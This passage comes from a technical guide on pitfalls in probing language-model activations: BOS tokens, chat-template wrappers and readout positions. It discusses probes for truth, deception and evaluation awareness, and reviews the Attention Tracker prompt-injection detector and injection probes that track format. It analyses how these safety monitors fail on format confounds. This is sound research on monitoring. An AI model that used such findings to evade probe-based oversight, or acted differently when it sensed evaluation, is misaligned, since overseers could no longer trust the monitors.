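This could matter a great deal for a truth probe that reads the last token. If Mistral processes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." like the text in this test, the probe reads a vector with massive activations when the BOS token is missing and an ordinary vector when it is present. A probe trained in one condition and used in the other would receive very different input, even for the same sentence and readout position.

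Oh and colleagues report that LLaMA-2, in contrast, responds to the starting position and not to the BOS token. The swap experiment by Kiya and colleagues contradicts the claim about the BOS token, which stayed a sink in the middle of the text. Their result is an average over 100 texts and is probably more reliable.

Owen and colleagues ran each model with and without a BOS token. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only with the token. The three Gemma-3 models they tested had massive activations in both conditions, but these were much smaller without the token.

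Owen and colleagues trained their own LLaMA model, always with a BOS token, and its attention concentrated on that token. When they left the token out of the input, the attention became less concentrated and split between the first word and the full stop.

### What removal does to the model's predictions

Owen and colleagues also measured perplexity in both conditions. On WikiText, the results were:

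| Model | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 5.12 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 10.88 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.06 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 11.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 8.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 14.35 |

Without a BOS token, Gemma-7B's perplexity is far worse than the roughly 256,000 that would result from random guessing, with every token in its vocabulary given the same probability. The model is no longer working in such a run, so a probe trained on its activations reveals little about the model in normal use.

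Losing the massive activations does not fully explain the damage from removing the BOS token. In Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B, zeroing these activations while keeping the token did far less harm than removing it. However, Owen and colleagues zeroed the values only in the layer where they first appeared. Later layers may have partly rebuilt them, since the largest activations in Gemma models can keep growing from layer to layer.

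In the upper half of the table, the BOS token has little apparent effect outside the Gemma family, but these texts were up to 4,096 tokens long, so an effect on the first few dozen tokens would barely change the average. Peng and colleagues used texts of at most 64 tokens, which are closer to the single sentences in many probing datasets. They report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Removing the BOS token raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.22 to 3.32 in Llama-3.2-1B, so perplexity rose by about 14% and 11%. In Mistral, the loss fell from 2.44 to 2.39, so the model predicted short texts slightly better without the BOS token, which its tokenizer adds.

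Perplexity is only an indirect guide for probing. Removing the BOS token hardly changes Mistral's perplexity, but it moves the massive activations to another token. These studies did not train probes both with and without BOS, so they do not show how much the choice affects probe accuracy or AUROC.

### Findings that depend on the choice

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran their experiments without a BOS token by default. They added one only as a check in LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. The massive activations persisted in all three models. Owen and colleagues object that this default does not match how most models are trained and used.

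For several models, the later tests with a BOS token support the original findings. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B, for example, ruins its predictions with or without the token. But a researcher who applied the original procedure to Gemma-2-9B would wrongly conclude that the model has no massive activations, because they appear only when the input starts with a BOS token.

Results for Mistral-7B differ between papers. Sun, Chen and colleagues list the starting token among the places where the model has massive activations. Oh and colleagues found none there without a BOS token, and the sink rate of 3.4% is consistent with their finding. The papers may have used different versions of the model or different texts. Either way, a statement about where Mistral's extreme activations occur is incomplete unless it specifies whether the input had a BOS token.

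### How an input ends up with two BOS tokens

The opposite mistake is adding the BOS token twice, which typically happens when code applies a chat template and then tokenizes the result in a separate step. A well-documented case is Attention Tracker (Kuo-Han Hung and colleagues, 2025), a detector for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. Kawasaki and Lee found and corrected the error when they built on the original code for *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026).

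Attention Tracker uses attention weights instead of the residual stream, but like many probes it depends on exact token positions. For selected attention heads, it adds up the attention that the last token gives to the user's instruction, A(I), and to the external data, A(D). It then computes

focus score = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

and averages this over the heads. A low score suggests that the data has drawn the model's attention away from the instruction. The error arose as follows:

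1. The code applied the chat template and asked for a text string instead of token ids. In the templates of Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, this string already begins with the BOS token, written out as text.
2. The code passed the string to the tokenizer. By default, the tokenizer's option add_special_tokens is on, so it put a second BOS token in front.
3. Every token after the first BOS token was now one position later than the code expected.
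4. To find out how long the instruction and the data were, the code tokenized each of them separately. The same default added a BOS token each time, so both lengths came out one too high.

Suppose the code is written to read a ten-token instruction at positions 5 to 14. The extra BOS token moves the instruction to positions 6 to 15. The code then reads a template marker as the instruction's first token and misses its last token, without raising an error. If the code also counts eleven tokens in the instruction, it still raises no error but reads positions 5 to 15, which include the marker as well as the whole instruction.

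Kawasaki and Lee fixed the problem by setting add_special_tokens to False in all three tokenizer calls, so that only the template could add a BOS token. They say that the shift in position did not affect Qwen2, because its template contains no BOS token, but that its length counts were still too high. The claim about length counts is hard to reconcile with Kiya and colleagues' finding that Qwen2's tokenizer adds no BOS token. If that finding is right, Qwen2's length counts were already correct.

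Kawasaki and Lee give results only for the corrected code, so it is unclear how much the error affected the published scores. Even with the correction, Attention Tracker performed close to chance for most model families on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, so the duplicate token does not explain its weakness there.

### How much a second BOS token matters

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that duplicated special tokens hurt performance and recommends the same fix. In the forum thread *two BOS token id is right?*, a user with a doubled BOS token noticed no loss in performance but found that the extra token complicated the masks that control which tokens count in attention and training.

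Measurements by Peng and colleagues are consistent with both statements. A second BOS token raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.22 to 3.27 in Llama-3.2-1B, increasing perplexity by 2% and 5%, respectively. Few users would notice the difference in the models' answers. With eight BOS tokens, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B doubled.

A second BOS token may change the activations more than the predictions. Kiya and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B texts that contained a repeated word and one different word. When two copies of the repeated word came before the different one, both copies had massive activations and they shared the attention. The first token received more than half of the attention in 67% of heads when one copy came before the different word, but in only 2% when two did. These were random words, not BOS tokens, but two BOS tokens should have the same effect because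 their value vectors are also identical. Code that drops only the first position to remove the extreme vector would then keep a second one.

The bug has appeared in many places. The forum post *Special tokens inconsistency* shows it for Cohere's Aya-23-8B. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, removes duplicates, but this could fail if the program's settings didn't match the template's. *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* corrected this.

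Training code can duplicate the BOS token too. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, forum user irvingjr points out that SFTTrainer, a common fine-tuning tool in the TRL library, also turns on add_special_tokens. If someone used it to fine-tune a model on text that already had the chat template applied, the model learned from inputs with two BOS tokens. Removing the duplicate then departs from the fine-tuning format, so inputs with one and two BOS tokens are worth comparing.

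### Why a fragment should not get its own BOS token

Researchers often tokenize part of a prompt separately, for example to count its tokens or to find the position of a particular word. The TransformerLens documentation warns repeatedly that the BOS token belongs only at the start of the whole input, and recommends checking this setting first when positions are off by one. If "Sydney" is the sixth token of a sentence without a BOS token, a search that adds one places it seventh, which is correct only if the model's input also has a BOS token.

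An extra BOS token does more harm if the fragment becomes part of the input. In the middle of a text, it can become an attention sink with massive activations, as it did in Mistral, and it also changes the context of every later token. A BOS token can end up there when code joins separately tokenized pieces, or when it processes the first half of a prompt, stores the keys and values, and later adds the second half.

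Even with the BOS token turned off, a tokenizer may split a piece of text differently when it is tokenized alone. *Tokenization Gotchas* compares two ways of preparing the same conversation for a Llama-2-style template, which puts the instruction marker in square brackets. When Hugging Face's template function built the whole string first, the opening bracket became token 29961, a bracket without a space before it. When the fine-tuning program Axolotl tokenized the pieces separately and joined the ids, the same bracket became token 518, which includes a space before it. Both versions look the same when printed as text, but the model receives different embeddings.

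It is therefore safer to tokenize the complete input once and locate the fragment inside it. Many tokenizers can return the character range each token covers, so you can find the tokens of a word or an instruction without counting them separately.

### How to check the input

The following checks take a few minutes for each combination of model and library.

1. Print the token ids of one example immediately before they enter the model, together with the text of each token. A separate call to the tokenizer may use different settings from the code that extracts the activations.

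2. Count the BOS tokens. Llama, Mistral and Gemma inputs should normally have exactly one, at the first position that is not padding. Qwen inputs should have none unless the researcher has deliberately added some other token in its place. In GPT-2, where the BOS token shares its id with the end-of-text token, the position matters as well as the count.

3. Compare the lengths (norms) of the residual vectors at the first few positions and at the first full stop, in a middle layer. In most Llama models, one very long vector at the first position is normal. A second one right after it suggests a duplicate BOS token. In Mistral, an ordinary first vector and a very long one at the first full stop suggest that the BOS token is missing, as does the absence of any extreme vector in Gemma 2. This check cannot replace the first two, because a Llama model has a long first vector with or without a BOS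 token.

4. Match the format that the model saw in training. The tokenizer's default is a good first guess, and the model's documentation or training code may confirm it. If the answer is still unclear, measure perplexity in both conditions on texts about as long as those in the probing dataset. A large gap, as in Gemma, settles the matter. A small one, as in Mistral, doesn't, and it is then worth training and testing the probe both ways.

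5. Use the same setting wherever the probe runs. The code that trains a probe often uses a research library, while the code that applies it runs in a serving program with other defaults. Comparing the ids that both programs produce for the same text will reveal a missing or duplicate token.

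## Wrapping the text in a prompt or chat template

Before probing a text, researchers often put an instruction in front of it, add "Answer:" at the end, or apply the chat template that the model saw in training. These additions can change a probe's score more than switching to another model. If the two classes are formatted differently, a probe can also score well by detecting the format instead of the property it is meant to detect.

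### What the added text changes

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) writes out two chat templates. The LLaDA template consists of a start token, a header naming the user's role, the message, an end-of-turn marker and a header that opens the assistant's turn. The Dream template uses different markers and adds a default system message, "You are a helpful assistant." Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 use similar markers. Two researchers who applied "the chat template without a system prompt" may therefore have given their models different text.

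Because attention is causal, text before a sentence can change all of the sentence's activations, while text after it leaves them unchanged but changes which token comes last. With "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", a last-token probe reads the full stop if the sentence stands alone, the colon if "Answer:" follows, and part of the assistant's header if the chat template adds one at the end. A probe that averages over the whole prompt includes the added tokens, so if a 70-token instruction accompanies a 30-token task, 70% of the tokens averaged come from the instruction.

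Invisible characters can also change results. During Noël's project, a data file kept Windows line endings, which are two characters instead of one. This changed how the tokenizer split the prompts and reversed the sign of a headline result.

System prompts clearly affect activations. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) combined 100 queries with 19 system prompts from five categories. A linear classifier identified the category from the difference between each activation and a reference activation, with an average accuracy of 97.8% over 14 models, where chance was 21%. The classifier may have recognised the individual prompts rather than what each category has in common. Either way, if two classes have different system prompts, a probe could separate them by the prompts alone.

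### The wrapper experiment

Noël measured how much the wording of an instruction matters for probes of evaluation awareness. The experiment used six texts that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, which give 36 pairs, or wrappers. For an evaluation text E, a deployment text D and tasks t₁ to t_n, the probe direction is

w = (1/n) × sum over i of [h(E, t_i) − h(D, t_i)]

where h is the activation averaged over the prompt's tokens. The task text is the same in both terms, down to the byte, so only the wrapper differs. Noël then scored each direction on 400 other prompts with the labels "testing" and "deployment", with the best layer counting.

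The two wrappers that gave opposite trends with model size on the four Qwen2.5 models share the same evaluation text, which describes a trial watched by human supervisors. One wrapper's deployment text described an agent in the middle of a job (a correlation of +0.94), and the other's described a private everyday chat (−0.82). A third deployment text, about a production service answering requests from an app, gave a correlation of −0.02, with scores of 0.158, 0.170, 0.247 and 0.130 from the smallest model to the largest. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Changing the evaluation text while keeping the deployment text reversed the sign just as easily.

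The directions themselves also depend on the wrapper. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they agree, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two directions from the same wrapper, built on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from two different wrappers had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task was enough to recover a wrapper's direction with a cosine of 0.99, so the direction depends almost entirely on the two instruction texts rather than the tasks.

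About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all wrappers, while 40% was specific to the evaluation text and 32% to the deployment text. A general representation of being evaluated would have to lie in the common part, but that part could also reflect other things the six evaluation texts share. With activations from the last token only, the cosine was 0.35 between different wrappers and still 0.98 within the same wrapper, so averaging over the wrapper's own tokens does not explain the disagreement between wrappers.

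Research on steering vectors, which people add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, has similar results. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors with seven types of prompt. The vectors often differed in direction, but no prompt type was clearly better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors built on the same datasets with different prompt types. But the vectors tended to work well on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types, so a low cosine does not prove that two directions behave differently in use.

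### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, to find where the differences in score come from. It treats each score as a sum of effects from the model, the wrapper, the test items, and their interactions. On the Qwen2.5 models, the model's own effect accounted for 0.8% of the variance.

Much of the rest came from the interaction between wrapper and model, which means that the ranking of the models depends on the wrapper. Suppose model A scores 0.20 and model B 0.15 with one wrapper, and the scores are reversed with another. More test items would only confirm both rankings. In Noël's data, the smallest of the four models had the highest score under 11 wrappers, and the largest had the highest score under 14.

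The reliability of a comparison with k wrappers and n blocks of test items is

V_model / (V_model + V_model×wrapper / k + V_model×item / n + V_rest / (k·n))

where each V is the variance from that source. A value of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only real differences between models, and 0.80 is a conventional minimum. With one wrapper and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541. Pipeline choices that published descriptions leave open added even more variance when Noël included them in the analysis.

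With only four models, even a correlation of 0.94 just misses the usual 5% level of significance. The agreement between separate halves of the test items cannot show that other models would behave in the same way. Noël therefore repeated the experiment on two more model families, running Qwen3 both with and without its thinking mode:

| Models | Number of sizes | Range of correlations | Wrappers with a positive trend | Variance due to the model |
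|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 6 | −0.654 to +0.977 | 67% | 2.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

In every family, the score rises with model size under some wrappers and falls under others, and the interaction between wrapper and model is larger than the model's own effect. The problem is smaller on OLMo-2, where the score rises under five of the six wrappers and the model's share of the variance is sixteen times that on Qwen2.5. The 0.8% figure therefore applies to only one family.

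One could object that the range of correlations is so wide only because Noël wrote an unusually varied set of wrappers. Noël replies that the correlations from two published studies with opposite signs both fall inside the range. This is a weak defence, because the range covers nearly everything between −1 and +1. A better one is that the texts that gave +0.94 and −0.82 are both ordinary descriptions of how people use a chatbot or an agent, and nothing in the method favours one over the other.

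### When the two classes differ in format

Although the wrapper determines the direction, what a high score means depends on the test set. In Noël's test set, the "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to testing, and "write", "message" and "me" to deployment. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. Any direction that responds to the multiple-choice format will do well on this set, even if it has nothing to do with evaluation. Word counts also separated a standard set of harmful and harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.993.

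With classes this different, even a random direction picks up some of the contrast. Let δ be the difference between the class means, Σ the covariance within the classes and d the number of dimensions. Along a random direction of length one, the squared distance between the means averages |δ|²/d, and the variance averages tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. The d cancels in the ratio, which gives

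AUROC ≈ Φ(√(|δ|² / (2·tr(Σ))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Noël's data the formula predicts 0.570 at a single layer, and random directions actually reached 0.599. Picking the best of 24 to 36 layers then raises the reported score further.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests of matching length. Devbunova then had another language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark as casual evaluation prompts. A second probe trained on all four kinds of text. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

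| Probe | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluation prompts | Casual user requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format in both mismatched groups. Tone was not the cause, because when the user requests were rewritten in academic language but kept their free form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. The second probe looks much better, but it may have learned to recognise the source of a prompt rather than its purpose, since its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts.

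The same problem affects probes for prompt injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that the usual test compares the moment an agent reads an injected instruction with other moments in the same conversation. Predictions from seven numbers about position and text length, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test. They then compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in a run without the injection, and with a "look-alike", a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. In applications seen in training, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes over six models. Adding such cases to the training data as negatives, adding plain-text attacks as positives, and using a regularised classifier cut these figures to 17% and 11%. In new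 applications, however, the retrained probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

Even when a direction is built from prompts in matching formats, format differences between the test classes can still confound the results. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The direction distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real chat conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. The researchers acknowledge that the two test sources differ in topic, style and length, but think surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs. However, Noël's directions also came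 from matched pairs, and they changed with the wording. One pair of phrases and a test set whose classes differ in format cannot show whether the models represent being evaluated.

### Probes under changed instructions and writing styles

Results for truth probes are more varied, and in some cases the probe still worked. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on the last token of true and false statements, either bare or placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions from these two formats were nearly at right angles in the early and middle layers for simple facts about cities. But differently worded questions about correctness gave very similar directions.

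Their control experiments show which part of the wrapper mattered:

- With the question in front but no "Answer:" at the end, the direction stayed close to that of the bare statement.
- Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference.
- A nonsense sentence in front, with "Answer:" at the end, also changed the direction, but less than a real question did.

The position of the last token probably explains much of this. The suffix moves the probe from the end of the statement to a token where the model is about to give a verdict, and the question determines what that verdict is about. This can help the probe generalize. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on city facts with bare statements and 1.0 with the instructions.

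*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) also found that a fixed ending helped. Probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with the true or false claim, but failed when the conversation continued after it. Adding the same closing request to every input, asking the model to consider truth and lies in the conversation, greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations. A request to count letters also improved transfer, but by less, so part of the benefit comes simply from ending all inputs in the same way. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations of each format and topic separately, so their results concern only the probe's direction, and a threshold from one format may still fail on another.

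*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) provides the best evidence that a probe can still work when the style of the text changes. A language model rewrote 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. The chat template and the closing yes-or-no question stayed the same. Probes trained on the textbook versions had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in that style, and this fell by an average of 0.095 in the other styles. It fell by 0.21 on a different exam dataset.

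The loss is about a third of the probes' performance above chance, although Mishra and colleagues call the probes largely robust to style. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 depending on how they chose the layer. Training on all four styles recovered 0.061 of the loss and reduced performance on textbook prose by at most 0.03. Thresholds were far less stable than rankings. In one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles.

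The effect of a prompt may also depend on how the probe represents its input. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tested probes whose inputs are the angles between an activation and the activations of a fixed set of examples. When these probes were transferred to another model, switching from the standard prompt to a minimal one changed their AUROC by only about one percentage point. AUROC fell more for probes used on their original model.

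### Testing the chat template apart from the wording

Most of these experiments changed the words and kept the template, or changed both. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested the same content with and without the template. All six models were less accurate on the tasks with the template, usually by a substantial amount. The template evidently changes how these models process a task, but the experiment did not use probes.

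Noël comes closer with two comparisons. In the first, Qwen3's two template settings gave nearly the same results (see the table above). Noël had predicted that the difference between renderings would matter more in larger models, but it did not. The second uses Manek's published probe, whose code contains two renderings, one using the system message and the other using the user's turn. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, directions with scrambled labels scored 0.148 on average in one rendering and 0.206 in the other. The published score of 0.211 is clearly above the first average but not the second, so where the template puts a text can determine whether a result counts as a finding.

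The effect of the template can also be hard to separate from differences between model families. Gemma-2-2b-it has no system role, so Noël had to move the instruction into the user's turn for that model. A difference between Gemma and Qwen could come from either the model or the position of the instruction. None of these studies trained the same probe on the same texts with and without a chat template, so their results don't show how much the template alone changes AUROC.

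### Choosing a format

The best format for a monitor is the one the deployed model receives, including the system message, the role markers and the opening of the assistant's turn. The final string is worth saving along with the template's name, because a default system message may not appear in the researcher's own code. If the traffic comes in several formats or writing styles, the training data should contain all of them, and the threshold needs to be checked separately for each.

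If a probe will only be used on text that follows one fixed instruction, it can be trained with that instruction. Supporting a claim about a concept or a comparison between models requires testing several independently written wrappers and reporting the result for each. If the ranking of the models changes between wrappers, the data do not support a ranking.

The two classes should have the same format in both the training and the test data. Ideally, each positive example is paired with a negative one that has the same template, instruction, position and approximate length, and differs only in the property of interest. Training a simple classifier on word counts, length and position will show whether the format reveals the label. A high score is harmless if the property consists of the words themselves, as in a filter for certain terms. For properties such as deception or evaluation awareness,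 a high score means the test set needs better matched examples before a probe's score can count as evidence.

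## Choosing the token position at which to read

In some studies, reading a different token, or combining several, changes whether a probe finds a property at all or in which layer the property seems to arise. In other studies, neighbouring positions give practically the same result.

### What each position can contain

Suppose a user asks a chat model for the capital of Australia, and it answers: "The capital is Sydney, a city on the coast." A probe for factual errors could read at any of these places:

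| Readout | Token in the example | What the activation can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | marker that opens the assistant's turn | the question and the model's preparation for its answer |
| Exact answer token | "Sydney" | the question and the answer up to this word |
| Last content token | "coast" | the question and every word of the answer |
| Final punctuation | full stop | the same, at a token that many texts share |
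| End-of-turn marker | marker that closes the assistant's turn | the same, at a token that all conversations share |
| Window | for example, the last 16 tokens | the end of the text, from several positions |
| All tokens | the whole answer or conversation | every stage of the text, including tokens before the error |

Because attention is causal, the activation at "Sydney" cannot depend on a later word such as "coast". The model uses the activation just before "Sydney" to predict the next word, so that activation may already point to the city, but it cannot reflect anything later in the answer. Activations at later tokens can draw on more of the text, so they tend to be more informative. *Monkey Jump* (2026), a paper on efficient fine-tuning, reports a test of this with linear classifiers on several tasks. At layer 23, their accuracy was 47% to 57% at the thirtieth token from the end and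 82% to 90% at the final token.

But causal attention only limits what a position can contain. Information about an earlier word reaches the last token only if some attention head carries it there, and it has to share the vector with everything else used to predict the next token. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives this reason for combining positions: each activation holds the earlier context in compressed and filtered form, so several together may contain a signal that no single one retains.

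Template markers have the advantage that a marker such as the end-of-turn token has the same embedding in every conversation. Any difference between two conversations at that token must therefore have arrived through attention, and a probe cannot read the label from the token itself, as it could from the words "Sydney" and "Canberra". In the first layers, however, attention has brought little information to the marker.

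### Ways of combining tokens

Let x_t be the activation at token t, s_t = w·x_t its probe score, and T the number of tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines several ways of turning the token scores into one score for the text:

mean = (s_1 + … + s_T) / T

maximum = max(s_1, …, s_T)

maximum of rolling means = the largest average over any k neighbouring tokens

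softmax = a_1 s_1 + … + a_T s_T, where a_t = exp(s_t/φ) / (exp(s_1/φ) + … + exp(s_T/φ))

The softmax version lies between the first two. With a very large φ, all tokens get the same weight and the result is the mean. As φ approaches zero, the highest score gets all the weight.

An attention probe learns the weights separately from the scores. It has two trained vectors, q and v:

attention = a_1 (v·x_1) + … + a_T (v·x_T), where a_t = exp(q·x_t) / (exp(q·x_1) + … + exp(q·x_T))

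The vector q determines where the probe reads, and v determines what it reads there. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, then use several such pairs and add up their results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores of three attention probes with different random starting points. An attention probe can learn to give nearly all its weight to the last token, so in principle it can do anything a last-token probe does. With little training data, it may still do worse because it has more to learn.

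The mean dilutes a brief signal. If five tokens score 4 and all others score 0, the mean is 0.2 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.02 in a text of 1,000. The maximum is 4 in both, but false alarms are more likely in longer texts. If each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a false alarm occurs in about 10% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts. A rolling mean reduces this problem because several neighbouring tokens have to score highly together. The extreme values of the first token can also dominate a mean over all tokens.

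"Max pooling" has a different meaning in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which takes the largest value in each activation dimension across tokens before applying the probe. The resulting vector may combine values from many tokens, so it may not resemble any single token's activation.

### What well-known probes read

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) lists the token positions that earlier studies used. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark read the final token of the input for their truth probes. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for deception by averaging scores across every token of the model's response. Wes Gurnee and Tegmark read the last token of a name to study what a model represents about places and dates. Curt Tigges and colleagues found that models partly summarise sentiment at punctuation marks.

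These choices suit the tasks, because a one-sentence statement is complete at its last token, whereas a deceptive response can contain the lie anywhere. For refusal, the end of the prompt is a natural place to look, because the model is about to start its answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses the next-token probabilities at this position to estimate whether a model will refuse, since refusals tend to begin with the same few tokens, such as "I" in Gemma 2B.

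*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tracks the signal for a correct answer from the end of the question to the end of the response. The signal was strong immediately after the prompt and weakened as the model wrote. It peaked at the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Columbia" for a question about the capital of South Carolina (an example from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, 2026). It rose again towards the end of the response but stayed below that peak. The best single choice was the last token of the exact answer, and the token right after it performed similarly.

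The two strong positions, the end of the prompt and the exact answer, probably measure different things. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* interprets the signal after the prompt as reflecting the model's general ability to answer the question. The model has not written its answer at that point, so a probe there predicts whether it will succeed, while a probe at the answer token can classify the particular answer as right or wrong. Probing the exact answer also requires locating it first, which is easy for a short answer like "Columbia" but may be impossible for an essay or a piece of advice.

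### Last token, mean and maximum compared

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) provides a careful comparison on three models. The truthfulness probes judged answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the sentiment probes judged restaurant and business reviews. The table shows the AUROC of the last-token probe and how much it changed with the other readouts:

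| Property | Model | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

The maximum was worse in all six cases. The mean was slightly worse for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment, though none of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This pattern makes sense because a review expresses its sentiment throughout, while the truth of an answer may depend on a single word.

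The results for the maximum are weaker evidence about max pooling than they seem, because the researchers computed the probe direction from last-token activations and then applied it to every token of the text. For the mean, they computed a new direction from averaged activations. The maximum might have done better with a direction trained on all positions, but they did not try this.

Dimofte and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they probed the reasoning of a model that steers an agent through a grid. Their probes predicted the agent's next move, for which chance accuracy is 25%. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on sentence-final punctuation reached 58.0% accuracy on such tokens but only 41.3% on randomly chosen tokens. A probe trained on random tokens reached 51.8% on punctuation and 50.9% on random tokens. A probe that will score every token should therefore be trained on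 many kinds of token.

In other comparisons, the best choice depended on the concept or the layer. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum worked best for social topics and corporate governance. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that rhetorical questions could be detected in earlier layers from averaged activations than from the last token. In deeper layers the last token generally did better, with an AUROC of around 0.8, and averaging had no overall advantage.

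Sometimes the exact position hardly matters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares three tokens between the user's message and the model's answer: the end-of-turn marker, the token naming the assistant's role, and the newline after it. On Gemma-3, probes at these positions differed by less than 0.01 in their correlation with the model's preferences. On Qwen-3, probes at the two later tokens did slightly better than those at the end-of-turn marker. The three tokens are adjacent and the same in every prompt, so their activations probably carry much the same information.

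### When the readout changes the conclusion

Heidari and colleagues built their probes for evaluation awareness from the last token of each prompt. In five of their six models, the probe separated evaluation prompts from real user chats best beyond the first few layers. But in Nemotron3-49B, the probe's AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to 0.5 in all later ones, which would suggest that the model loses the distinction soon after reading the prompt.

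They therefore added a second readout for this model, the average probe score over all prompt tokens. With this readout, the middle layers did separate the two groups, but in the wrong direction. The AUROC was about 0.3, so in roughly 70% of pairs the prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK looked more like ordinary use than the user chat did. The threshold had been set on two other benchmarks, one on school mathematics and one on common misconceptions, and the score direction that fitted those was reversed on MASK.

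Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark. This is weak evidence of evaluation awareness, because a direction that represents being evaluated should point the same way for every benchmark. They tested random directions only with the last-token readout, where the AUROC stayed near 0.5. Noël, who averaged over tokens, found that random directions reached about 0.6 on a similar comparison, so the mean readout needs its own random-direction control. Heidari and colleagues do not settle why the last-token signal is confined to the early layers of Nemotron3-49B, but they suggest, among other explanations, that the model's later training spread the information over more tokens.

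They also found that the probe scores barely predicted whether a model would write that it was being tested, and reading the last token of the response instead of the prompt did not change this.

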